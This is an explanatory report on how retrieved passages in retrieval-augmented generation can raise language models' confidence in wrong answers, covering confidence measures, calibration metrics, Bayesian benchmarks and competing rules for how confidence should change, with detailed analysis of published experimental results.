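# How retrieved passages raise a language model's confidence in wrong answers

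## What counts as confidence, and when is a rise in it a fault?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages that seem relevant to a question, in an encyclopedia, a company's files or the web, and places them in a language model's prompt before the model answers. In closed-book answering, the model has only what it learned in training. Developers adopted RAG because training leaves gaps in what a model knows, and good passages do make its answers more accurate. But in several experiments, models also looked or sounded more certain after receiving useless or misleading text, which is a problem for anyone who uses that certainty to decide which answers to check. A rise in confidence is not always a fault, though, and telling the cases apart requires careful definitions.

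### One question, four kinds of passage

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) uses the question "What is the name of Manchester United's stadium?" as an illustration, with Old Trafford as the right answer and Wembley Stadium as a plausible wrong one. A search could return four kinds of passage. A gold passage supports the correct answer (e.g. a history of Old Trafford that gives it as the club's home ground). A partial passage is on the right topic but does not contain enough to answer the question (e.g. an account of the club's early years that does not mention where it plays). An irrelevant passage has nothing to do with the question (e.g. a description of the life cycle of the salmon). A false passage supports a wrong answer (e.g. an invented news item about a match at "United's home ground, Wembley").

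*NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the scheme from earlier work on noisy retrieval and applies it to confidence. It calls partial passages "relevant" and false ones "counterfactual". Some of its partial passages concern the right club but lack the needed fact, some give the right kind of fact about another club, and some offer only general background. A passage about Liverpool's ground could easily supply a wrong answer, so the line between partial and false passages is not sharp.

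The same label can mean different things in different experiments. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) label some passages irrelevant, even though they chose them to resemble the question in wording and meaning, to make the test hard. Many of these would probably count as partial under the other scheme. Often the whole set of passages is what matters, and it gives the model sufficient context if it contains enough information to answer the question.

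### Three measures of confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) prompts models for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability the model gives is its stated confidence. Ordinary users can see it, and researchers can obtain it from commercial models whose developers do not release the underlying probabilities. But it is itself generated text, and it changes with the phrasing of the request.

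Token-level confidence comes from the machinery underneath. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get small products for no better reason than their length, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ after a prompt $x$:

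$$c_{\text{token}} = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right)^{1/T}$$

If a model gives "Old" a probability of 0.4 and then "Trafford" 0.9, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean 0.6.

The $x in this formula covers everything that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and varied only the text before each answer. The average token-level confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The wording of the instruction made far more difference than the position of the answer. Retrieved passages are also part of $x$, so an experimenter who adds passages and rewrites the instructions at the same time cannot tell which change moved the score.

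The third measure, agreement across samples, needs no access to the model's internals. The experimenter asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and calculates the share of replies that give the most common answer. If eight out of ten replies are "Old Trafford", the score is 0.8. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the measure is coarse, because with ten samples it can move only in steps of 0.1. It also requires a rule for when two replies count as the same. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups replies that imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.

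Many papers report entropy, which summarises how widely the probability spreads over the possible answers:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th answer, or its share of the samples. Ten identical replies give an entropy of 0, an eight-to-two split gives 0.50, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. The same formula applies to the probabilities of single tokens. If entropy falls after the model receives passages, its confidence has risen.

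A false passage could lead a model to answer "Wembley" ten times out of ten. Agreement would be perfect and entropy zero, but the answer would still be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method detects arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, but not errors that a model makes consistently.

The measures can also give different results for the same model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that token probabilities may match accuracy well where stated confidence does not, or the reverse. A finding about one measure is therefore weak evidence about another. They also include a looser signal, the hedges and refusals that people read in a reply.

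### Calibration and its metrics

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who worked mainly on image and document classifiers, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Their paper did much to establish expected calibration error (ECE) as the usual yardstick. To compute it, one sorts the $n$ answers into groups by confidence (commonly ten groups: up to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group $B_m$ by its size:

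$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the grouping. It is the average squared distance between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both measures, and both require the confidence score to be a probability. Raw entropy is not a probability, and agreement across samples is one only in a loose sense.

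AUROC makes no such demand. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes, any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. ECE depends on the level of confidence, so either measure can get worse while the other stays the same.

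The last metric is the plainest, mean confidence on wrong answers. If $W$ is the set of questions that the model gets wrong, it is

$$\bar{c}_W = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{i \in W} c_i$$

A figure for a model's confidence in wrong answers should appear beside the same figure for right answers, because a high score on wrong answers is more worrying when right answers score no higher. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) separates the two groups and finds little difference in confidence between them.

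Developers of the leading models rarely publish these numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, first closed-book and then with retrieved passages. The figures are invented.

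| | Closed-book | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40, each at 0.75 | 55, each at 0.90 |
| Wrong answers | 60, each at 0.50 | 45, each at 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Mean confidence | 0.60 | 0.855 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0.20 | 0.305 |
| ECE (ten groups) | 0.40 | 0.415 |
| Brier score | 0.175 | 0.294 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.80 |

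Accuracy rose but calibration worsened, by an amount that depends on the metric. The simple gap between mean confidence and accuracy grew by half, while ECE barely changed. The metrics differ because right answers at 0.75 confidence are underconfident and wrong answers at 0.50 are overconfident. These errors partly cancel in the overall average, but here they add up in ECE, which computes the gap within each of ten confidence groups before averaging. With only one group, ECE would equal the simple gap.

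AUROC did not change, because every right answer still has higher confidence than every wrong one. But the change matters to a reader who accepts any answer at 0.70 or above and checks the rest. This reader would accept the 40 right answers and no wrong ones when the model works closed-book, but all 100 answers, 45 of them wrong, when it is given passages. A cutoff of 0.85 would again separate all the right answers from the wrong ones, but the reader would have to know to raise it.

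ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave every closed-book answer a confidence of 0.40 would have an ECE of zero, because 40% of its answers are right, but an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence would be the same for every answer. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this degenerate case as a reason to report both metrics. The model's Brier score would be 0.24, worse than the 0.175 in the table.

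Three claims about the example are easy to confuse. The first is that confidence rose, from 0.60 to 0.855. This is not a fault in itself, since evidence should make a model more confident. The second is that confidence rose more than accuracy, by 0.255 compared with 0.15, so the model became more overconfident on average. The third, which bears most directly on misplaced trust, is that confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.50 to 0.80.

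That last claim can hold even when the overall figures look good. If the passages had been good enough to make 90 answers right, at 0.90 confidence, and leave only 10 wrong, at 0.80, mean confidence would be 0.89 and accuracy 0.90. ECE would fall to 0.17 and the Brier score to 0.073. But confidence on wrong answers would still have risen by the same amount, so the user would see fewer errors but find each one harder to spot.

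### Which wrong answers, and compared with what?

Mean confidence on wrong answers rose from 0.50 to 0.80, but the two averages cover different sets of questions, the 60 that the model got wrong closed-book and the 45 that it got wrong with passages. Suppose that its closed-book confidence was 0.20 on 15 of the 60 and 0.60 on the other 45, and that the passages corrected the first 15. The mean would rise from 0.50 to 0.60 even if the model's confidence in each remaining error stayed the same. A third of the apparent rise would then come from which questions dropped out.

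The remedy is to compare questions that are wrong in every condition. Soudani and colleagues track the questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer before and after retrieval. This set leaves out answers that change from right to wrong after retrieval, which may be the most harmful ones, so they track those questions separately. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) also isolate this change. They draw 15 answers to each question under each condition and select the questions that go from mostly right with no passage to mostly wrong with a misleading one.

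Refusals can also change which questions are compared. Zhou, Huang and colleagues exclude refusals when they compute calibration, so if passages make a model refuse more often, the scores with and without passages cover different questions. A stricter control is to keep the text that the model rates the same. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) does this with partly finished chains of reasoning, and stated confidence in the same reasoning is higher on average when extra context surrounds it.

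Whether retrieval appears to raise confidence also depends on the baseline. Soudani and colleagues compare answers after retrieval with closed-book answers, which shows how the passages affect a model that would otherwise have relied on its training. Liu and colleagues' controlled test starts with a single gold passage and adds two unhelpful ones. This shows the effect of the unhelpful passages when the evidence is already present, but it cannot show whether the model is more confident than it would have been without retrieval. Suppose a model's mean confidence is 0.60 closed-book, 0.75 with an irrelevant passage and 0.95 with a gold one. Confidence with the irrelevant passage is 0.15 higher than the closed-book baseline but 0.20 lower than the gold-passage baseline.

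When the baseline gives the model only the gold passage, calibration can worsen without any rise in confidence. If adding a false passage cuts accuracy from 0.90 to 0.60 while confidence stays at 0.90, confidence goes from matching accuracy to exceeding it by 0.30, and the fault is that confidence did not fall.

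## How should confidence change when passages are added?

Showing that a passage inflated a model's confidence requires knowing what the confidence should have been. Probability theory gives a figure if the passage's reliability is known. Researchers who study RAG have mostly written simpler rules, which cover whether confidence should rise or fall but not by how much. Two such sets, five axioms from Soudani and colleagues and three rules from Liu and colleagues, give opposite advice about false passages.

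### What Bayes' rule requires

Let $H$ be the claim that a candidate answer is right and $E$ the arrival of a particular passage. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more likely the passage is to turn up if the answer is right than if it is wrong. Suppose a model gives Old Trafford a probability of 0.10 closed-book, which is odds of 1 to 9. A passage with a likelihood ratio of 20 changes the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of about 0.69. The passage therefore justifies an increase of almost 0.60. An increase to 0.95 would be too large, because it would require a likelihood ratio of 171.

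A passage about salmon is equally likely to turn up whichever ground United play at, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.10. In a real search, such a passage could hardly count in favour of the answer and might count slightly against it, because a decent search engine should find something about a famous stadium.

The ratio of 20 has to come from somewhere, and it comes mostly from the reliability of the source. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, work out the case of a source that names the right answer with probability $r$ and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong ones. With four possible answers, the likelihood ratio for the answer it names is $3r/(1-r)$, which gives these results for an answer that starts at 0.10:

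| Reliability of the source | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.87 | 20 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 57 | 0.86 |

A source that is right a quarter of the time does no better than a random guess among four answers, so its answer should not change confidence. Confidence should also depend on which wrong answers a source tends to give. If 80% of the wrong pages about United's ground name Wembley, a page that names Wembley is weaker evidence for it than the table suggests. At a reliability of 0.87, the ratio drops from 20 to about 8, and confidence in Wembley should rise from 0.10 to 0.48 instead of 0.69.

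Passages that repeat the same observation should count as one. Two independent passages, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, would together raise confidence in the answer from 0.10 to 0.98. Two copies of the same news item should raise it only to 0.69, the same as one copy. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) bases its Bayesian targets on the number of distinct underlying observations, not the number of reports.

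Language models do not seem to follow Bayes' rule closely, even when the prompt states how reliable a source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, on multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy. Under Bayes' rule, raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the hinted answer by 361, but it multiplied them by only about 4.3 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. Both models also moved towards the hint when the stated accuracy was 25%, or even zero. They could use another form of negative evidence, and moved away from an answer when the prompt said a professor had called it wrong. The hints were single lines rather than retrieved passages, but they test the relevant skill of giving a source no more weight than its reliability justifies.

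### Five axioms

Outside such experiments, nobody hands the model a value of $r$. Soudani and colleagues avoid the need for one by comparing a model's answer before and after retrieval and asking only whether its uncertainty should go up or down. Stated in terms of confidence, with their stadium example, the axioms are:

1. *Positively consistent.* The model answers "Old Trafford" both times and the passage supports it. Confidence should rise.
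2. *Negatively consistent.* The model answers "Wembley" both times although the passage contradicts it. Confidence should fall.
3. *Positively changed.* The model switches from "Wembley" to "Old Trafford", which the passage supports. It should be more confident in the new answer than it was in the old one.
4. *Negatively changed.* The model switches from "Old Trafford" to "Wembley", against the passage. It should be less confident in the new answer than it was in the old one.
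5. *Neutrally consistent.* The passage has nothing to do with the question and the answer stays the same. Confidence should stay about the same too.

The scheme assumes that the context is factually correct and does not contradict itself about the question. Under these assumptions, an answer that the passage supports is right and an answer that it contradicts is wrong. Axioms 3 and 4 then follow from the principle that a wrong answer should carry more uncertainty than a right one. The other three axioms rest on intuition, as the paper acknowledges.

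Axioms 1, 2 and 5 match Bayes' rule for likelihood ratios above, below and equal to 1, respectively. Axiom 3 matches it only if the source is trustworthy enough. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to Wembley, 0.30 to Old Trafford and 0.10 to other grounds, then reads a passage that favours Old Trafford by a ratio of 3. Old Trafford becomes the best answer, at 0.56. The model has updated correctly and changed to the right answer, but it is less confident than before, which breaks Axiom 3. A fully trustworthy passage would have made the model certain of Old Trafford, and the axiom would have held. Axiom 4 covers a model that abandons an answer because a passage supported it, which a Bayesian would never do. In effect, it requires a model that has misread its evidence to show some doubt.

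The list also has gaps. Soudani and colleagues point out that it does not cover a model that changes its answer when the passage contradicts both the old answer and the new one. It also does not cover a model that changes its answer after an irrelevant passage, because Axiom 5 applies only when the answer stays the same. The axioms do not specify how much confidence should change, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.99 after adding a mediocre web page would satisfy Axiom 1. Even so, none of the existing methods the paper tested satisfied all five axioms.

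### Three rules for noisy passages

Liu and colleagues start from the opposite worry, that retrieval often returns bad passages. Their NOVA rules (the NAACL rules in the first version of the paper) describe what an ideal model would output, both answer and confidence:

1. *Conflict Independence.* If the retrieved set includes a false passage, the model should give the answer and confidence that it would have given closed-book.
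2. *Noise Invariance.* Irrelevant passages should make no difference. The output should be the same as if somebody had removed them.
3. *Parametric Fallback.* If no gold passage is present, the model should again answer as it would closed-book. ("Parametric" knowledge is what a model learned in training and stores in its parameters.)

Noise Invariance is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 1. The two fallback rules are cruder because they ignore any evidence in the passages they discard. For example, a partial passage might rule out one candidate without answering the question, and under Parametric Fallback the model would ignore that evidence.

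Conflict Independence can discard much more information. Suppose there are four possible grounds, with Old Trafford at 0.40, Wembley at 0.10 and the other two at 0.25 each. Two independent passages arrive, each from a source of reliability 0.87, one naming Old Trafford and the other Wembley. Bayes' rule raises Old Trafford to 0.76, because the passages cancel only in the comparison between Old Trafford and Wembley, and both count against the other two grounds. Liu and colleagues propose to treat such conflicting evidence as a null signal, which would leave Old Trafford at 0.40.

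In one example from the paper, a model was asked which planet the alien father of Maggie from *The Simpsons* comes from. One passage correctly gave Rigel VII, and two false ones gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before training, the model chose Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. After training on the rules, it noted the contradiction, fell back on its own knowledge and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. Its calibration improved greatly, but its new answer appeared in none of the passages, even though one of them contained the correct answer.

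Falling back to closed-book confidence does not guarantee low confidence either. Under the rule, a model that was 95% sure of a wrong answer closed-book should remain 95% sure. This matters in practice because closed-book confidence was worse calibrated than confidence with retrieved passages in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Across four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average ECE of stated confidence was 0.54 to 0.68 closed-book and 0.41 to 0.58 with retrieved passages. Their training therefore adjusts the confidence as well as teaching the fallback.

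### A false passage against a correct belief

Suppose a model correctly answers "Old Trafford" closed-book, and the search then returns a single passage, an invented news item that gives United's home ground as Wembley. Under the NOVA rules as stated, the model should keep its answer and its confidence. Applying the axioms by comparing the answers with the passage gives the opposite result. A model that stays with Old Trafford contradicts the passage and should lose confidence (Axiom 2), while a model that switches to Wembley now agrees with the passage and should be more confident than before (Axiom 3). Applied this way, the axioms would count the failure this report describes, higher confidence in a wrong answer, as correct behavior.

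Soudani and colleagues could fairly reply that their first assumption excludes this case. But their experiments use ordinary search methods over Wikipedia, which don't guarantee that each passage is right, and they check the axioms in two ways that give different results here. One uses a classifier to judge whether the passage contradicts the answer. The other compares the model's answers with the known correct one, regardless of what the passage says. Under the second method, a switch from Old Trafford to Wembley is a change from right to wrong, so Axiom 4 applies.

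| After the false passage, the model | Axioms, judged by the passage | Axioms, judged by the correct answer | NOVA rules as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps "Old Trafford" | confidence should fall | confidence should rise | confidence should not change |
| switches to "Wembley" | confidence should rise | confidence should fall | the model should not switch |

Under Bayes' rule, how much a passage should change a model's confidence depends on how reliable its source is. Suppose a model gives Old Trafford a probability of 0.70 and Wembley and two other grounds 0.10 each, then retrieves a passage that names Wembley. If sources of this kind are right half the time, Old Trafford should fall to 0.58 and remain the answer. If they are right 87% of the time, Wembley should become the answer at 0.69. Wembley overtakes Old Trafford when reliability exceeds 70%. So a model can be fairly confident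 in a wrong answer without having reasoned badly, provided that it is given many such passages and most of them are true.

### Could a model apply the NOVA rules?

Conflict Independence depends on whether a passage is false, which Liu and colleagues define by comparing the passage with the correct answer. A model that already knew the correct answer would not need the passages. Liu and colleagues have the true labels when they build and filter their training data, but the model has none when it answers real questions.

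Instead of relying on whether a passage is false, the prompt they use in practice relies on something a model can observe. It asks the model to label each passage by whether it indicates an answer, "regardless of whether the suggested answer is correct or not". If several passages indicate answers and contradict each other, the model should use its own knowledge. If they agree, or if only one indicates an answer, the model should follow the passages. The prompt therefore instructs the model to follow the lone Wembley passage, which is consistent with the axioms but contrary to the formal rules. It would also instruct the model to follow two false passages that agree.

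Liu and colleagues defend the fallback as a cautious policy for calibration, not as the best way to find the truth. They accept that a contradictory passage may be correct and that a model's own knowledge may be out of date, especially on obscure or fast-changing subjects. They argue that a model often cannot determine which source is right, and in those cases should not base high confidence on either. This is reasonable, but it supports lowering confidence more than returning to the closed-book answer.

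Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule for choosing between passage and model can work everywhere. When the two disagree, the odds that the passage is right depend on how often each source is right in such conflicts, multiplied by the weight of any evidence that distinguishes them. A fixed rule ignores how often each source is right, so it must do badly wherever passages are much better or much worse than its designer expected. They tested this on questions whose supporting facts they could make right or wrong, scoring each method by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the supplied facts or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Two methods that started from the model's own knowledge avoided those losses but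 scored only 40 and 1 when the facts were right.

The size of the disagreement between the model and the context does not help either. In Llama-3.1-8B, a standard measure of how far wrong contexts moved the model's predictions averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was not. Pham Van and Tran instead have the user state how often the context is right. When given the true share, their system beat the best existing method at every mixture of right and wrong contexts, by up to 26 points.

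A different standard measures accuracy instead of confidence. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) calls a model "situatedly faithful" if it answers correctly whether the context is right or wrong, and averages its accuracy over the two cases. Even a model that judges sources perfectly is limited by what it already knows, because a wrong passage doesn't supply the correct answer. If it gets 40% of questions right closed-book, it can reach at most 70%, the average of 100% with right passages and 40% with wrong ones.

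Under Bayes' rule, Axiom 5 and the NOVA rules, irrelevant passages should not raise confidence. An experiment that adds random text and finds higher confidence has therefore found a fault by all three standards. The right level of confidence is harder to determine for false passages, because it depends on how reliable the retrieved passages are, which prompts usually leave out. Soudani and colleagues tell the model to use "either the provided document or your memorized knowledge", and Liu and colleagues, in their basic prompt, tell it only that it will receive some retrieved passages. Neither prompt indicates how often those passages are true.

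## Do a model's probabilities look more certain whatever the passages say?

A model's probabilities often look more certain whatever the passages say, but not always. Soudani and colleagues gave two small models a passage picked at random from a collection of Wikipedia text, and agreement across sampled answers rose on all three of their question sets. Token-level confidence usually rose too, but on one set it mostly fell. More worryingly, on two of the three sets, when a passage from an ordinary search turned a right answer into a wrong one, most measures showed more confidence in the wrong answer than in the original right one.

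### Two models and seven measures

The models were Meta's Llama2-chat 7B, released in 2023, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B v0.3. Each answered about 3,000 short factual questions from each of three collections: NQ-open, which contains questions people typed into Google; TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions; and PopQA, which contains questions about mostly obscure people, places and works.

Each model answered every question closed-book, then again with text from each of five sources. From worst to best, these were a random passage, three ordinary search methods, and the gold passage. The search methods, in the same order, were BM25, which matches words; Contriever, a neural network that matches meaning; and BM25 with a second model that reorders its results. PopQA has no marked gold passages, so Soudani and colleagues used the summary at the top of the relevant Wikipedia article. That summary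 may not contain the answer, so some of these "gold" passages were probably partial.

To measure confidence, they sampled ten answers to each question and calculated seven scores, all of which go down as confidence goes up. Four use token probabilities. The simplest, predictive entropy, averages the negative logarithm of the probability of each sampled answer $r_b$ after the prompt $x$:

$$\text{PE} = -\frac{1}{10} \sum_{b=1}^{10} \ln P(r_b \mid x)$$

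Semantic entropy first pools the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing. The other two are variants of these that use a method called MARS to give more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning.

The remaining three scores measure how much the ten answers agree with each other, without using probabilities. The first is the average dissimilarity between pairs of answers. The second, eccentricity, is the spread of the answers around their common centre. The third is calculated from the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between answers. It amounts to a soft count of distinct answers, which is 1 if all ten agree and 10 if no two have anything in common.

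### Random text against gold passages

With Llama2 on PopQA, average predictive entropy was 1.29 closed-book, 1.11 with an irrelevant passage and 0.34 with a gold one. The probability of a typical sampled answer was 0.28, 0.33 and 0.71 respectively. The table gives the same comparison for both models and all three question sets, along with the soft count of distinct answers.

| | Predictive entropy: closed-book | Irrelevant | Gold | Distinct answers: closed-book | Irrelevant | Gold |
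|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2, NQ-open | 1.98 | 1.92 | 1.19 | 3.06 | 2.48 | 1.21 |
| Llama2, TriviaQA | 1.14 | 1.42 | 0.96 | 2.52 | 2.21 | 1.68 |
| Llama2, PopQA | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.34 | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, NQ-open | 1.98 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 2.83 | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.65 | 1.41 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

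Every change from closed-book in the table is statistically significant (p < 0.01) except the small fall from 1.98 to 1.92. Soudani and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that adding any context lowers uncertainty. They compared an irrelevant passage with no passage 42 times, across two models, three question sets and seven uncertainty measures. Uncertainty fell in 36 comparisons (34 significantly) and rose in six (five significantly). All six rises were on TriviaQA, in measures that use token probabilities. On the three measures that use agreement, uncertainty fell significantly every time.

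TriviaQA may differ because the models already knew more of the answers. Judging by the paper's percentages, Llama2 got roughly 46% of TriviaQA right without passages, compared with about 20% of NQ-open and 16% of PopQA. Random text can distract a model from an answer it knows, but there is less to distract it from when it is choosing among several guesses.

Llama2's certainty clearly depended on the content of the passages. On PopQA the gold passage lowered its predictive entropy about five times as much as the random one. The evidence is weaker for Mistral. On PopQA its ten answers agreed as closely after a random passage as after a gold one, with a count of 1.08 in both cases. On NQ-open its predictive entropy and both MARS scores were slightly lower after the random passage than after the gold one, so a user who saw only those scores would have had no sign that the search had failed.

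Some of the agreement among Mistral's replies could come from refusals. If a model replies ten times that the document does not mention the subject, measures based on agreement will show near-perfect certainty, even though the model has not given a confident answer. Soudani and colleagues score each reply by whether it matches the correct answer word for word, and have no separate category for refusals.

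### The instruction changed too

A larger problem with comparing these figures to the closed-book ones is that the instruction changed when the passage was added. The closed-book prompt was only "Answer the question", followed by the question. The prompt with a passage said that the model "MUST respond with an answer (max 10 tokens)" and could use the document or its memory. Kim and Kang's experiments on prompt wording show how far an instruction alone can move token-level confidence. Here, the token limit could make the model look more certain by shortening its answers. Predictive entropy as defined above multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so shorter answers score as more certain. Short answers also leave less room for ten samples to differ.

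The experiment doesn't measure how much of the drop from 1.29 to 1.11 comes from the longer instruction. That would take a control with the same instruction and either no passage or an empty one. Without it, the instruction could account for the whole drop, or could even have hidden a larger effect. Comparisons between passages are safer, because the irrelevant and gold passages came with the same instruction. They support the finding that Mistral's agreement hardly depended on relevance, but they don't show that irrelevant text by itself raised agreement.

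One result suggests that the instruction did not lower uncertainty in every case. Soudani and colleagues tested their axiom that confidence should stay about the same when an irrelevant passage leaves the answer unchanged. For Llama2 on such questions from PopQA, predictive entropy rose slightly, from 0.897 to 0.909, and semantic entropy rose from 3.90 to 4.32, even though these prompts also contained the longer instruction.

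When Llama2 was given an unrelated passage, its average uncertainty rose on the questions whose answers stayed the same but fell over all questions, so it must have fallen on the questions whose answers changed. The paper does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from its averages. On average, then, the new answers looked more certain than the ones they replaced. Most of them were probably wrong, since irrelevant passages did not improve accuracy and Llama2 got few PopQA questions right to begin with.

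The pattern also holds for Llama2's predictive entropy on NQ-open, but not for Mistral's. Mistral's entropy on unchanged answers fell from 2.23 to 1.78, so it became more certain of the same answers. On PopQA, the paper counts Mistral as satisfying the axiom on every measure because no change was significant, but eccentricity rose from 0.059 to 0.362. This sixfold increase most likely failed the significance test because the group contained very few questions.

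### When retrieval turns a right answer into a wrong one

Search engines seldom return random text, so testing a model with irrelevant passages is artificial. Results with real searches are closer to what a user would see. The next table compares Llama2 on PopQA before and after it received a passage from Contriever. The question counts are inferred from percentages in the paper.

| Effect of retrieval on the answer | Questions | Semantic entropy | Distinct answers |
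|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 349 | 3.79 → 3.16 | 2.03 → 1.14 |
| Wrong, then right | 523 | 5.09 → 3.01 | 4.73 → 1.11 |
| Same wrong answer both times | 73 | 4.10 → 3.38 | 2.09 → 1.27 |
| Right, then wrong | 131 | 4.19 → 3.41 | 2.56 → 1.41 |

The last row covers questions that Llama2 answered correctly without retrieved passages but incorrectly with them. Its uncertainty should have risen on these questions, but average semantic entropy fell from 4.19 to 3.41. Five of the other six measures also fell significantly. The sixth, predictive entropy, fell from 1.01 to 0.56, but that change was not significant. The averages do not depend on a few extreme cases, since semantic entropy rose on only 38 of the 131 questions.

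After retrieval, Llama2's wrong answers still looked less certain than its right ones, with semantic entropy of about 3.4 compared with 3.0 to 3.2. But retrieval lowered the entropy of both, so wrong answers with a passage in the prompt had lower entropy than right answers had closed-book. If someone chose a cutoff by testing the model without retrieval and kept it after adding a search engine, they would miss a large share of the errors it was meant to catch.

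The effect is weaker elsewhere. With Contriever on NQ-open, five of Llama2's seven measures fell significantly when a right answer became wrong. On TriviaQA none did, and predictive entropy rose from 0.89 to 1.36, as uncertainty should when an answer becomes wrong. Mistral's results were similar: four measures fell significantly on NQ-open, five on PopQA and none on TriviaQA. Of the 42 comparisons in total, 20 are significant falls, four are significant rises (all on TriviaQA) and 18 are too small or too variable to be significant. Agreement across samples accounts for 12 of the 20 falls and the two versions of semantic entropy for seven, while plain predictive entropy never fell significantly.

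Better retrieval made the problem rarer but did not remove it. Given the gold passage, Llama2 still changed from a right answer to a wrong one on 87 PopQA questions, and semantic entropy on these questions fell from 4.83 to 3.69. The soft count of distinct answers rose on only seven of the 87.

Some of these rises in confidence could be reasonable, if Contriever returned false passages that the model had no reason to distrust. Soudani and colleagues' other check of the axioms helps test this, because it used a classifier to select the cases in which the passage contradicted Llama2's new answer but not its old one. Semantic entropy still fell significantly on all three question sets, including TriviaQA, where it went from 4.55 to 4.03. The classifier makes mistakes and treats a passage with no information about an answer as supporting it, but false passages are still unlikely to explain the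 whole effect.

Answers that were wrong from the start give a cleaner comparison because they are the same before and after retrieval. With Contriever, Llama2's uncertainty about these answers fell significantly on all three sets by five of the seven measures. Predictive entropy and its MARS variant did not change significantly on any set. The choice of measure matters here at least as much as the choice of model. A developer who monitored only predictive entropy would see little sign of the rising confidence that agreement measures show on all three sets.

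Neither group covers most of the errors. The four rows of the table add up to 1,076 of the 3,000 PopQA questions. On most of the others, Llama2 must have given one wrong answer closed-book and a different one after retrieval. No axiom covers these questions, so the paper gives no separate figures for them. Some of the changes are trivial, because the paper counts two answers as the same only if they match token for token, so "Wembley" and "Wembley Stadium" would count as different.

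### Can the scores still separate right from wrong?

Soudani and colleagues found that AUROC often fell after retrieval, except with gold passages. If retrieval had lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would not have changed, and the remedy would be a new cutoff. The paper plots most of these results and gives exact numbers only in a table for Contriever. For the four measures in that table, AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.73 with Llama2 and between 0.63 and 0.79 with Mistral, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

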